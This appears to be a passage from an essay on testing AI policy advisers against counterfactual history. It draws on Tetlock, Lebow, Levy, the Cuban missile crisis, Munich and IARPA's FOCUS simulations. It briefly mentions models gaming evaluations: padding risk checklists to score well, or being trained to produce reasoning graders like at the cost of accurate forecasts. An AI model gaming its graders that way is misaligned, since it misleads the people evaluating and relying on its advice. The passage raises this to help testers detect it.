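The tester can ask for forecasts under every option before checking which one the leader chose. For example, the adviser might give a 60 percent chance that the missiles leave Cuba by the end of 1962 if Kennedy orders a blockade, and a 30 percent chance that the Soviets move against Berlin if he orders an air strike. Kennedy ordered the blockade and the missiles left, so the first forecast gets a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The second can't be scored because he didn't order an air strike. An adviser who opposed the blockade can still earn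 a good score for predicting its results correctly.

A forecast has to specify exactly which action it assumes. Acheson argued that a blockade would not remove the missiles, and the Soviet Union withdrew them after a blockade, a threat of further action and a secret trade. Whether he was wrong depends on whether his forecast covered only the blockade or also what Kennedy did afterwards. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by asking for separate forecasts for a blockade with and without concessions, and scoring only the one whose assumed action matches what was done.

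The psychologist Tetlock (2015), in *Counterfactual History*, asked whether forecasters who are accurate about the chosen option are also more accurate about the others. His example was the invasion of Iraq. Suppose some forecasters had correctly predicted the sectarian conflict that followed. Tetlock thought their success was at least some evidence that they would also be more accurate about what would have happened without an invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that it depended on the knowledge involved. Predicting whether Washington would invade and predicting how Iraqis would respond take different kinds of expertise, but someone who is right about one question of Iraqi politics will probably be right about another.

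In 1962, a good forecast of how Moscow would react to a blockade was some evidence that the forecaster could also predict its reaction to an air strike, but almost no evidence that they could predict how many missiles the bombers would hit.

These scores also rarely test predictions about options that leaders expect to go badly, because leaders tend to reject them. If leaders always reject air strikes, an adviser can spend decades exaggerating or understating the dangers of bombing with no effect on its score.

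### Facts that the decision could not change

Some claims concern facts that were already fixed when the leader decided. Holland calls these "pre-exposure" variables. For example, the number of Soviet troops in Cuba on 20 October was the same whether Kennedy then chose a blockade or an invasion. Archives can therefore show that part of the case for an untried option was wrong.

| Claim on 20 October 1962 | What later evidence can settle |
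|---|---|
| 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel are in Cuba | False: there were almost 43,000 |
| The nuclear warheads may not have arrived | The first had been there since 4 October |
| An air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best | How many missiles there were and where, but not how many the bombers would have hit |
| Soviet troops would use nuclear weapons against an invasion | That they had the weapons and what their orders were, but not what they would have done |

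The first two rows count heavily against an invasion, although nobody tried one. An adviser who called an invasion safe because the island had few Soviet troops and no nuclear weapons gave a bad reason, and a tester can say so without guessing how an invasion would have turned out. The rows don't prove that an invasion would have failed or that the blockade was the best choice.

The tester should ask for probabilities here as well. An adviser who gave a 70 percent chance that nuclear warheads were already in Cuba gets a Brier score of 0.09, and one who said 50 percent gets 0.25. A single question proves little, but a set of decisions can supply hundreds. Penalising an adviser for repeating a wrong figure from the brief, such as McNamara's estimate, would be unfair. A fairer test is whether the adviser noticed how uncertain the figure was, and what it recommended in case the figure was too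 low.

A wrong fact matters only if the advice depended on it. To find out, the tester can run the brief again with 43,000 troops in place of McNamara's figure. If the model recommended an invasion the first time but not the second, its advice relied on the error. If it recommended an invasion both times, either it had other reasons or it ignored the number.

These checks can take decades, as they did for the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Governments may also declassify papers about their successes sooner than papers about their mistakes, so the claims a tester can check are not a random sample.

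### Considerations that proved decisive

An adviser may recommend the wrong option and still identify what mattered most. For the Cuban crisis, a tester could check whether a model's advice covered the American missiles in Turkey, what would happen during a blockade to the missiles already in Cuba, and the risk that a local incident could get out of control, as nearly happened when a U-2 was shot down on 27 October.

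This is the weakest of the three kinds of score, because calling a consideration "decisive" is a causal claim. Historians know that Kennedy offered the trade, but saying that it decided the crisis implies that Khrushchev would not have withdrawn without it. A tester can be more confident that a consideration came up in the later negotiations than that it changed their result, and should score only whether it came up.

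A model can also score well on a checklist by mentioning everything. If it lists 40 risks, it will probably include the right one, but a list that long is no use to a president. The tester can limit the model to five risks, ranked by importance, and ask what Kennedy should do differently because of each. "Consider the missiles in Turkey" would then score lower than a proposal to offer privately to remove them if the blockade fails to sway Khrushchev.

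### Luck

Even a complete record of every option would not settle whether a decision was good. Suppose kidnappers hold 50 hostages. A rescue raid has an 80 percent chance of saving all of them and a 20 percent chance of getting them all killed. If the government waits, the kidnappers will release 25 and kill the rest. The raid saves 40 people on average and waiting saves 25, so a government that wants to save as many as possible should order the raid, even though a complete record would show that waiting was better if the raid failed.

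Suppose the raid fails and all 50 die, when waiting would have saved 25 of them. The odds were still as good as the government thought, and the same choice would be right the next time. People who know the result tend to judge such decisions harshly. This is called outcome bias, and it also affects people who grade AI advice.

A single result is also weak evidence of how good an adviser is. If a good adviser's recommendations succeed 60 percent of the time and an ordinary one's 50 percent, and a tester initially considers a new adviser equally likely to be either, one success raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50 to about 55 percent. If the first result were a failure instead, the probability would fall to about 44 percent. A later section covers how many cases a tester would need.

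Advice about rare disasters is even harder to score. Suppose Kennedy's blockade had either a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. The crisis ended peacefully, which was likely either way, so learning this should lower the probability that the risk was one in ten only from 50 to about 47 percent. The outcome therefore gives little evidence about whether an adviser who called the blockade reckless or one who called it safe was right.

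One response is to ignore results and grade the reasoning. According to Tetlock, the US intelligence community does this, holding analysts responsible for how they reach their conclusions but not for whether their forecasts come true. In a forecasting tournament, his team told some participants that it would judge them on their reasoning, others on their accuracy, and a third group on both. Those judged on reasoning gave better explanations but less accurate forecasts than those judged on accuracy, and the third group fell in between. The participants were people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But a developer who trained an adviser only to produce reasoning that graders like would also risk making its forecasts less accurate, and scoring the forecasts as well would help to catch this.

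## Historians' rules for a plausible what-if

Many historians refuse to discuss what would have happened if a leader had chosen differently. The economic historian M. M. Postan wrote that "the might-have-beens of history are not a profitable subject of discussion". E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, dismissed such questions as parlour games. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) summarises Carr's complaint that what-if stories start at an arbitrary turning point, continue with speculation and tend to support whatever the author already believed.

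The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that historians can't do without counterfactuals: "in order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships, we construct unreal ones." Anyone who writes that the blockade ended the Cuban missile crisis implies that without it the crisis would have ended later or differently. Lebow (2000) points out in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that Carr also made such a claim when he described Stalin as having hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel tested the claim that railroads had built the American economy by estimating how it would have grown without them. He concluded that it would have grown only slightly more slowly.

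Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, restates Weber's argument in statistical terms. Researchers need more cases than proposed causes, and the surplus is measured in degrees of freedom, which is the number of cases minus the number of causes minus one. One crisis and one proposed cause, the blockade, give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so a researcher can't draw a conclusion from that crisis alone. The researcher has to add cases, either real crises without a blockade or an imagined version of this one.

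Researchers who add real cases still rely on a what-if. Leaders often choose an option because of private information, which can bias any comparison between crises. To rule this out, the researcher has to believe that the other causes in each crisis would have been much the same if its leader had chosen differently, which is itself a counterfactual. Fearon concludes only that researchers who use imagined cases should do so openly, not that such cases are reliable.

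Levy notes one exception, which is a claim that something was enough to produce a result. Saying that an American invasion of Cuba would have been enough to start a nuclear war, for example, leaves open what would have happened without an invasion. The wider dispute continues. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution, the historian Stephen Kotkin says he finds it hard to see how anyone could accept causal explanations in history but reject counterfactual ones.

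Testers of an AI adviser are in the same position as Carr. If they mark a model down for advising against Kennedy's blockade, they are assuming that the model's alternative would have gone worse. They can leave that assumption unstated or use a set of rules to argue for it.

### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed the rules that most later writers have started from. They call the imagined change the antecedent and the claimed result the consequent.

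The first criterion is clarity about both the changed event and its supposed outcome. An example is the claim that there would have been no war if Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Levy points out that Austria might have reacted differently if the assassin had never fired than if he had missed the archduke and killed his wife. "No war" is also vague, because it could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, and only that summer or for several years.

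Clarity also means changing one thing at a time, which can be difficult. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, a commentary on the six criteria, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. The answer depends on why the oatmeal was missing. He would have had bread if his children had finished the oatmeal, but not if he had skipped the shopping. He solves this by supposing that the oatmeal is gone and the rest of the kitchen is unchanged.

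The second criterion is cotenability, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The assumptions that link the antecedent to the consequent must be compatible with each other and with the antecedent. Fogel's argument about railroads is the standard example of one that fails this test. He argued in part that, without railroads, Americans would have had a strong reason to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The political theorist Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars would also have been able to build railroads. Levy thinks the argument might still work if laws or political pressure had blocked railroads but not cars, but it would then have to include those conditions.

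Virmajoki thinks people can take this criterion too far. If bacteria double every hour and there are 4,000 of them now, the number could not have been 8,000, given where they started. But we can still work out that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. The rule for what happens after the change has to stay true, even if the same rule makes the change impossible.

The third criterion, the minimal-rewrite rule, is that the antecedent should alter as few well-established facts as possible. This excludes questions such as what Napoleon would have done with missiles. Franz Ferdinand's survival meets the rule easily, because his procession took a wrong turn and his car happened to stop in front of the assassin. According to Lebow, Weber's reason for the rule was that the more we change people's goals and circumstances, the less we can predict what they will do. Levy adds that a rewrite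 is better if the imagined event was more likely at the time, and he thinks the assassination was more likely to fail than to succeed.

The remaining three criteria concern the evidence for the links. One is consistency with established theory. Fearon discusses political scientist Stephen Van Evera's claim that war in 1914 would have been very unlikely if Europe's leaders had understood how strong defence had become. The claim relies on the general idea that rational governments are slower to mobilise when attacking first brings no advantage. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have protected their countries' allies, and that this failure might have led to other wars. Sagan could say exactly which part he rejected because Van Evera had spelled out his imagined 1914.

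The rule that a what-if must be consistent with statistical regularities is easiest to meet where there are good records. To work out how Britain's First World War dead were distributed by age, the historian Jay Winter used prewar life-insurance tables to estimate how many men of each age would have died in peacetime, then compared these death rates with the real ones. His peacetime estimate is a counterfactual, but few people would call it a parlour game. The rule is harder to meet in diplomacy, where there are no comparable tables of how often ultimatums succeed.

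The last criterion, projectability, requires the principle behind a what-if to predict other cases correctly. Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but this regularity is accidental, so we can't infer from it what he would own if someone had given him a Nike shirt. "Soviet leaders back down when Washington stands firm" might be just as accidental if it is based only on October 1962. Testing it on other crises helps, but Virmajoki warns that a prediction may fail because some other assumption is wrong, such as that Moscow had noticed Washington standing firm.

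### Two stricter rules

The historian Niall Ferguson would limit what-ifs to alternatives that people at the time considered, as shown by documents from the period. The rule is convenient for testers because the options in the brief come from the same documents, but it excludes any option a model proposes that isn't in them. Even the blockade of Cuba might barely have met the rule on the morning of 16 October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers had hardly considered it.

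Lebow objects that Ferguson's rule excludes illness, accidents, bad weather and impulsive decisions, as well as the plans of anyone who did not dare to write them down. He also points out that Ferguson breaks the rule himself. In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson argues that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War, but the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan for one, and Ferguson himself calls the spending politically impossible. The historian Paul Schroeder argues, and Levy agrees, that historians should also examine options that leaders failed to see, provided they explain why the leaders missed them.

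In his chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's book, Fearon proposes a different restriction, that causes should be close in time and space to their supposed effects. He illustrates it with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a few simple rules. The next few steps are easy to predict, but over a long run small differences combine and the pattern becomes unpredictable. By this standard, a historian can discuss how the Soviets would have responded in the week after an air strike, but not how the strike would have changed the Cold War by 1980.

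### Lebow's objections and Levy's synthesis

Lebow thinks several of these criteria are unworkable. International relations has no generally accepted theories, so requiring what-ifs to fit such theories either excludes every what-if or lets each school of thought approve its own. Historians could apply Fearon's restriction only if they already knew which effects a change would have had, and the political scientist Steven Weber remarked that if they knew this, they would not need counterfactuals.

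The criteria also conflict. Most theories of international relations explain events by large structures, such as the number of great powers or whether states are democracies. Testing these theories requires changing one of those structures, for example by imagining a democratic Russia after 1918, and no small change to history could produce that. Schroeder similarly complained that "a major counterfactual... will change too much, and a minor one too little". Levy replies that small events sometimes have large effects, and that it is also useful to find that a change would have made no difference.

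Lebow lists eight criteria, keeping four of Tetlock and Belkin's in some form and adding four about what else an imagined change would bring with it. His example is the claim that if Richard Nixon had won the close 1960 election, he would have bombed the missile sites in Cuba. The claim sounds reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, but he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to send missiles to.

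Levy combined the lists fifteen years later. He treats statistical regularities and projectability as parts of consistency with theory, and accepts documents and case studies when statistics aren't available.

| Rule | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the change and its result clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linking assumptions must hold together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite as little as possible | Yes | Where possible | Yes |
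| Fit established theory | Yes | Name the theories used | Yes, including ones that hold only in some conditions |
| Fit statistical regularities | Yes | No | Other evidence will do |
| Make correct predictions elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes, as part of theory |
| Check what had to change first | No | Yes | Yes, as part of cotenability |
| Allow for side effects | No | Yes | Yes, as part of minimal rewriting |
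| Beware of long chains | No | Yes | Yes, as closeness in time |
| Ask what could bring the old outcome back | No | Yes | Yes |
| Get the starting conditions right | No | No | Yes |
| Compare with a rival what-if | No | No | Yes |

What-if arguments can easily overlook events that would bring the original outcome back. Some historians think a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 was an important cause of the escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Kennedy on Cuba, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars," meaning that another would have come along soon. An opponent can also restore the original outcome on purpose. Lebow argued that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy answers that German leaders would have seen this coming and had every reason to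 start the war before then.

Even Lebow claims only that his criteria help to weed out bad what-ifs. None of the lists can show that one is true.

### Confronting Hitler in 1938

In September 1938, Adolf Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, negotiated with him, and at Munich Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany have the region. Winston Churchill, who held no office, had wanted an alliance to defend Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain had already removed critics from the Foreign Office. According to The New York Review of Books, he ousted its most senior official, Robert Vansittart, who opposed appeasement, and replaced the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden. Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, and Britain was at war by September.

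Yuen Foong Khong examined this case in *Confronting Hitler and Its Consequences*, a chapter of Tetlock and Belkin's book. Lebow cites the chapter to show that historians can research this question, because German documents offer evidence of when it became too late to deter Hitler. Peden (2022), in *Counterfactuals and Conclusions*, takes Churchill's alternative further by imagining him in Chamberlain's place, first as chancellor of the exchequer and then as prime minister.

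"Confronting Hitler" could mean threatening war so that he would back down, or fighting in 1938 instead of 1939. The threat works only if Hitler gives up the Sudetenland. Fighting in 1938 could have turned out better than waiting even if the threat had failed, and Churchill argued that it would have. An article from the International Churchill Society gives his reasons: Britain and France were better prepared in 1938, and the Czechs were far more formidable than the Poles, whom Hitler defeated quickly a year later.

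The minimal-rewrite rule is a serious obstacle, because Chamberlain had heard this advice and didn't want it. Under Levy's version, an option counts as a minimal rewrite if leaders overlooked it, but not if they thought it unaffordable, not worthwhile or politically dangerous. British leaders did worry about public support. When France asked Britain to mobilise over the Rhineland in 1936, Chamberlain's predecessor Stanley Baldwin replied that the British people wanted peace, according to the International Churchill Society (2015).

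Replacing Chamberlain with Churchill avoids having to change Chamberlain's mind, and changing a leader usually alters less of the world than changing a political system. But Chamberlain became chancellor in 1931, so Peden's scenario starts seven years before Munich. Peden thinks Churchill would have rearmed faster and taken more risks with the economy, so cotenability rules out combining Churchill's willingness to fight with Britain's actual 1938 budgets. Diplomacy would have changed less, since Peden finds that Churchill would not have used force over the Rhineland or Austria either.

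The theory behind the threat is that dictators back down when they meet resolve. Lebow describes this as one of the main policy lessons people drew from the 1930s, and points out that it assumes firmness would have restrained Hitler. Using the theory as evidence about 1938 would therefore be circular. Statistics are little help, because Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found that the data sets used to test deterrence were ideological in their choice of cases and in which ones they counted as Western successes.

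Projectability requires testing the theory on other cases. Britain threatened war over Poland in 1939 and Hitler invaded anyway, though he may have doubted the threat because of Munich. In 1962, Kennedy thought Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he doubted American resolve. But according to Lebow, Soviet evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggests that Khrushchev overestimated Kennedy's resolve and sent the missiles secretly because he expected the US Navy to stop an open shipment. The theory does badly in both cases, but neither settles what Hitler would have done in 1938.

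Confrontation satisfies Ferguson's rule, since people at the time argued openly for it. Fearon's rule would allow a claim about Hitler's reply in the following weeks but exclude most claims about the length of the war. Even a successful threat might only have delayed the war, because Hitler could have backed down over the Sudetenland and tried again later. The New York Review of Books recounts that in November 1937 he told his generals that Germany had to fight for living space by 1943.

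The rival what-if is that fighting in 1938 would have gone worse, because Munich gave Britain another year to arm. The historian Williamson Murray, working in German and British archives, found instead that the balance of power shifted greatly in Germany's favour after Munich. The International Churchill Society also quotes a German defence committee's judgement, from October 1938, that an economic catastrophe would have been inevitable if tension had continued past the tenth of that month. The Society is not neutral about Churchill, but the committee had no reason to favour him. But Peden doubts that Churchill could have built an effective alliance, and notes that British air power was not formidable in 1938.

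Peden concludes that nobody can say with certainty whether it would have been better to fight in 1938. The answer depends partly on what "better" means. Churchill's course might have involved sacrificing Ethiopia to win Italian support and letting Stalin decide between peace and war.

The German committee's finding is evidence about what would have happened, but it can't count for or against Churchill's judgment, because he could not have read it in September. Similarly, a historian may use everything that has come out since to assess the untried option, but anyone grading an AI's advice should use only what was in the brief.

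### How quickly a chain weakens

Every what-if about strategy depends on a chain of several steps. Suppose Britain threatens war in 1938, and each of the following steps has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The 80 percent figure is invented, and most historians would probably consider it too high.

1. France agrees to fight for Czechoslovakia.
2. The Soviet Union joins them.
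3. Hitler believes the threat.
4. He gives up the Sudetenland rather than fight.
5. He doesn't start a war over something else in the next few years.

The chance that all five hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33 percent. Each step is likely, but the story as a whole is twice as likely to fail as to come true. The result is also sensitive to small disagreements about the links:

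| Chance of each link | Three links | Five links | Eight links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

Lebow makes the same point with a deliberately absurd story in which Mozart lives to 65, his new style holds back Romanticism and nationalism, and Europe avoids both world wars. Even if each step has a 50 percent chance, a chain of five steps has only about a 3 percent chance of happening. He thinks most interesting what-ifs are no more probable than this one, because they begin with a small, believable change and then need a long series of other events.

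But 33 percent is the chance of one particular story, and other stories might also end well. If France and Britain had threatened war and Hitler had attacked anyway, Germany might still have lost sooner than it did. If half of the broken chains lead to something better than the real war, the chance of a better result is 0.328 + 0.672 × 0.5 = 0.664, or 66 percent. Lebow therefore wants historians to say whether they mean one specific world, a group of worlds with something in common, or any world except the real one.

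Multiplying the probabilities of each step also makes real events look more inevitable than they were, which Lebow calls a "conservative bias". Each alternative is improbable by itself, so the actual outcome seems to have had no serious competitor, even though it was improbable beforehand too. On 20 October 1962, a peaceful end to the Cuban crisis required Soviet ships to respect the blockade, local commanders to avoid starting a battle, Kennedy to hold back if they failed, Khrushchev to accept a deal and both sides to carry it out. If each had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five was also about 33 percent. It would be unfair to give a model's air strike 33 percent and the blockade 100 percent just because we know the blockade worked.

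### Checking the claim that a model's option would have gone better

Testers can turn these rules into a checklist, to be completed for each recommendation that differs from what the leader did.

1. Write the option as an order that the leader could have given on the decision date. Say what "better" means and by what date. "Bomb the missile sites on 23 October, with fewer deaths by the end of 1962 than in the real crisis" is clear enough to argue about.
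2. Suppose that the leader gives the order, and leave everything else as it was that morning. If the story needs a different leader, list what that person would already have changed.
3. List every assumption between the order and the result, and check that they can all be true together. An air strike can't be both a complete surprise and the result of a public ultimatum.
4. Give the evidence for each assumption, including any real case in which a similar one failed.
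5. Work out how the opponent would have responded, and whether the response could have brought back the original outcome or a worse one.
6. Estimate the chance of each link, given the earlier ones, and multiply. Then add the chance of a better result by other routes.
7. Do the same for the option that the leader chose, as it looked on the decision date.
8. Ask someone else to write the strongest case that the model's option would have gone worse, and put it through the same checks.

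A what-if should produce a range of probabilities over a short period, and that range will often include both better and worse outcomes. Virmajoki suggests running a what-if under several theories instead of looking for the right one. If an air strike looks bad whether Khrushchev was cautious or reckless, the tester can be more confident in that answer than if it depended on his temperament.

Several of these rules count against bold advice. Cautious advice usually resembles what governments have done before, so it has more precedents and statistics to support it than an unusual proposal does. Bold plans often have immediate drawbacks and distant benefits, and a rule that favours short-term claims will count the drawbacks and leave out the benefits. Bold plans also tend to need more causal links. A tester who rejected every recommendation that failed a rule would favour advisers who stay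 close to what the leader did, so the result would be something like an agreement score.

The minimal-rewrite rule has the strongest effect of this kind, because leaders nearly always have reasons for rejecting advice. If those reasons disqualify an option, almost no rejected advice can turn out to have been right. Virmajoki's oatmeal example suggests a better use of the rule. A historian explaining why Chamberlain did not confront Hitler has to ask how likely he was to do it, but a tester only has to suppose that he did and leave the conditions behind his refusal unchanged. The British public would still have been divided, and British air power would still have been weak.

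A strict reading of Levy's rule would have ruled out a trade over the missiles in Turkey on 20 October 1962, because Kennedy had considered it and thought it too damaging politically, but he offered the trade seven days later.

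## How accurately people and models judge what would have happened

A tester who uses the checklist for what-ifs gets a set of probabilities, such as the chance that Khrushchev would have answered an air strike on Cuba by moving against Berlin. Nobody can check that number, because Kennedy never ordered the strike. Researchers can check whether experts' answers depend on the theories they already hold, and whether their probabilities add up. More recently, they have also tested people and language models in simulated worlds, where they can run the alternative and see what happens.

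### Near misses that suit a theory

In his 1998 article *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock studied how professional observers of world politics respond to claims that history almost took a different course. Experts tended to reject these claims when they undermined a theory the experts held, a reaction Tetlock calls the "I was not almost wrong" defence. For example, the claim that the Cold War almost became a nuclear war weakens the case that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace.

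Tetlock also looked at experts whose forecasts had failed. They tended to accept claims that events had nearly gone as they predicted, which he calls the "I was almost right" defence. For example, someone who had expected hardliners to keep power in Moscow could say that the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 almost succeeded. Both tendencies were strongest among experts who preferred simple and definite explanations.

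Rejecting a near miss because of a theory isn't necessarily a mistake. If a theory has done well in many other cases, it should influence what we believe about a case that nobody observed. The results are more worrying together, because experts were sceptical of near misses only when scepticism protected their views. But the results can't show which experts were wrong, since nobody knows how close the coup came to succeeding.

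Tetlock gives a broader example in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz from about 2019. In the mid-1980s, neither American liberals nor conservatives expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's. Afterwards, conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have forced the change anyway. Each side presented its view as a fact about the 1980s, although both depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election.

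In the same interview, Tetlock says that when the experts in his early forecasting studies were 85 percent sure of something, it happened roughly 65 to 70 percent of the time. If experts are equally overconfident about what-ifs, the error compounds with each step in a chain of events. A five-step chain has a 44 percent chance of happening in full if each step has an 85 percent chance, but only a 12 to 17 percent chance if the true figure for each step is 65 to 70 percent.

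A tester who asks experts to judge a model's untried advice should therefore expect their disagreements to reflect views they already hold. Experts who think Soviet leaders backed down under pressure will probably rate an air strike on Cuba more highly than those who think pressure made those leaders reckless. The tester can ask about these views before showing anyone the advice, then check how much of the disagreement they explain. Averaging the panel's ratings would hide the disagreement, and the result would depend on how many experts of each kind the tester had invited.

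### More detail, more probability

People can also contradict themselves. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, published in 2001, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to judge how likely a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had been at successive points, and how likely a more violent one had been. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two probabilities at each point should add up to 100 percent.

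Some of the experts judged the violent endings as a single group. Others first broke it into more specific possibilities, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. Breaking the violent endings down made them seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities then added up to more than 100 percent.

Here is how this can happen, with invented numbers:

| Possible ending | Judged as two groups | Judged in detail |
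|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 70% | 70% |
| Violent | 30% | |
| Conventional fighting, only around Cuba | | 20% |
| Conventional fighting that spreads to Berlin | | 15% |
| Any use of nuclear weapons | | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 117% |

Each number in the last column looks reasonable, but the total for the violent endings has risen from 30 to 47 percent without any new evidence. The tester could scale the column down to add up to 100 percent, which would make a peaceful ending 60 percent likely. But that figure depends on how finely the tester divided the violent endings, and it would probably be lower if the list had six kinds of war instead of three.

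Imagining alternatives in detail counteracts hindsight bias, but it can make too many alternatives seem too likely at once. The experts most affected were those more comfortable with complexity and uncertainty. One might otherwise choose them to judge what would have happened, because they were less likely to dismiss near misses that contradicted their theories.

This is a problem for the checklist, in which the tester estimates the chance of one story and then adds the chance of a better result by other routes. The more routes the tester lists, the better the model's option will tend to look. The tester can guard against this by asking one group of experts for the overall chance of a better result and another for the chance of each route. If the overall estimate is far from the total for the routes, the tester should report both. Describing the leader's option and the model's option in the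 same amount of detail also helps.

### Rewriting American policy on China

Scoblic and colleagues tried to measure the importance of past decisions by asking how much a different past would change what analysts believe about the present and the future. They did this without saying what would really have happened.

They began by interviewing 15 experts on US-China relations and reading the work of many more. They sorted the opinions into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each considers China to be. They then summarised each school in an 800-word essay, and each essay in 80 words.

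Next, they turned the schools' views into probabilities. They estimated that the school most worried about China was 80 percent confident that it was becoming more aggressive, while the least worried school put the chance at 30 percent. They also estimated what each school would say about five possible futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China gains a large technological lead over the United States.
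- China's military strength equals that of the United States.
- China runs into unexpected economic problems.
- The two countries cooperate on shared interests.

The schools differed most on military questions. For example, the most worried school gave military parity a 70 percent chance, while the least worried gave it 10 percent.

Scoblic and colleagues then changed the past in four ways that the experts had raised. In the first, the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to prepare its defences. In the second, it took a harder line over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. In the third, it stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it left in 2017, and in the fourth, it never invaded Afghanistan or Iraq. There were 20 original forecasts, one for each combination of four schools and five futures, and revising each for the four pasts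 gave 80 new ones.

When the scenario assumed that Taiwan had prepared more, the most worried school's estimate of the chance that China would lash out fell from 39 to 32 percent. When it assumed that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had not happened, the estimated chance that China would try to seize Taiwan fell by only 3 percentage points. No possible future went from clearly likely to clearly unlikely, and almost every change was within the original forecast's margin of error.

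The forecasts may have changed little partly because of how the method works. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one belief carries over to others. A different past first changes a school's view of China today, and only then its view of the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school gives military action a 45 percent chance if China is aggressive and 15 percent if it is not. If the school is 80 percent sure that China is aggressive, its forecast is:

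0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.39

The school's confidence that China is aggressive would have to fall by 23 points, to about 57 percent, to lower its forecast by only 7 points, to 32 percent. Scoblic and colleagues point out that such a small effect often surprises people who haven't done the arithmetic.

The larger limitation is that the researchers estimated the schools' probabilities themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have misread phrases such as "it is time to take seriously the possibility". They also left out events that others consider more important, including China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the 1999 American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. They call their standard "silver" because no gold standard exists for what would have happened.

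If the results are right, their preferred explanation is that experts concentrate on the wrong turning points. Following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they suggest that people most easily imagine undoing unusual events, which may not be the ones that mattered. They also cite Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which would lead hawks to favour what-ifs where toughness works and doves to favour ones where accommodation works. Tetlock's experts had defended their theories in much the same way.

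The same exercise could help to test an AI adviser. If a model recommends a different China policy and every school's forecasts stay nearly the same, the tester learns that none of the schools expects the change to matter much. The change could still have made a real difference, because all four schools could be wrong, as both liberals and conservatives were about Gorbachev.

### FOCUS and games that can be played again

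To measure this accuracy, researchers need a world in which they can go back and change a decision. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to do this. A 2020 version of IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains why. After a failure, an agency reviews what went wrong and concludes that its analysts would have avoided the mistake if, for example, they had double-checked their assumptions. The lesson from this counterfactual may become standard practice, but there was little evidence that such lessons were usually right.

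The programme used simulations, including a model of a pandemic and the computer game *Civilization V*, in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Tetlock says in the *Fireside Chat* that the game is like real history because it is complex, early events affect what is possible later, and chance plays a part. Teams had to judge, for instance, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team that included some of the best forecasters from an earlier IARPA tournament.

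As Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes, the researchers could run a simulation repeatedly with and without a change and calculate the true difference. Suppose the Incas attacked the Swedes in the original game, and the question is whether they would have done so if the Swedes had built a larger army. The organisers could go back to a saved position and play on 100 times from each starting point, with these invented results:

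| Starting point | Games in which the Incas attack |
|---|---|
| The original position | 70 of 100 |
| The same position with a larger Swedish army | 30 of 100 |

The larger army lowers the chance of an attack by 40 percentage points, from 70 to 30 percent. A forecaster who predicted a 40 percent chance of an attack with the larger army was off by 10 points, for a squared error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. The reruns also show that the attack in the original game was likely but not certain.

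Repeating the game makes the score much more precise. If the organisers played it only once with the larger army, a forecaster who gave the correct 30 percent would have an expected Brier score of 0.21, and one who said 40 percent would have 0.22. Luck in a single game would easily outweigh such a small difference.

The published results of FOCUS include little about how accurate people were. In its summary of the finished programme, IARPA reports that hundreds of people took part and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no scores. Scoblic and colleagues write that research in simulated worlds has reinforced an earlier finding that top forecasters can give surprisingly well-calibrated probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. They don't give figures either,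 and Tetlock, one of the three, competed in the programme. This is some evidence that people can become good at counterfactuals in a game, but a tester can't use it to estimate how large an error to expect.

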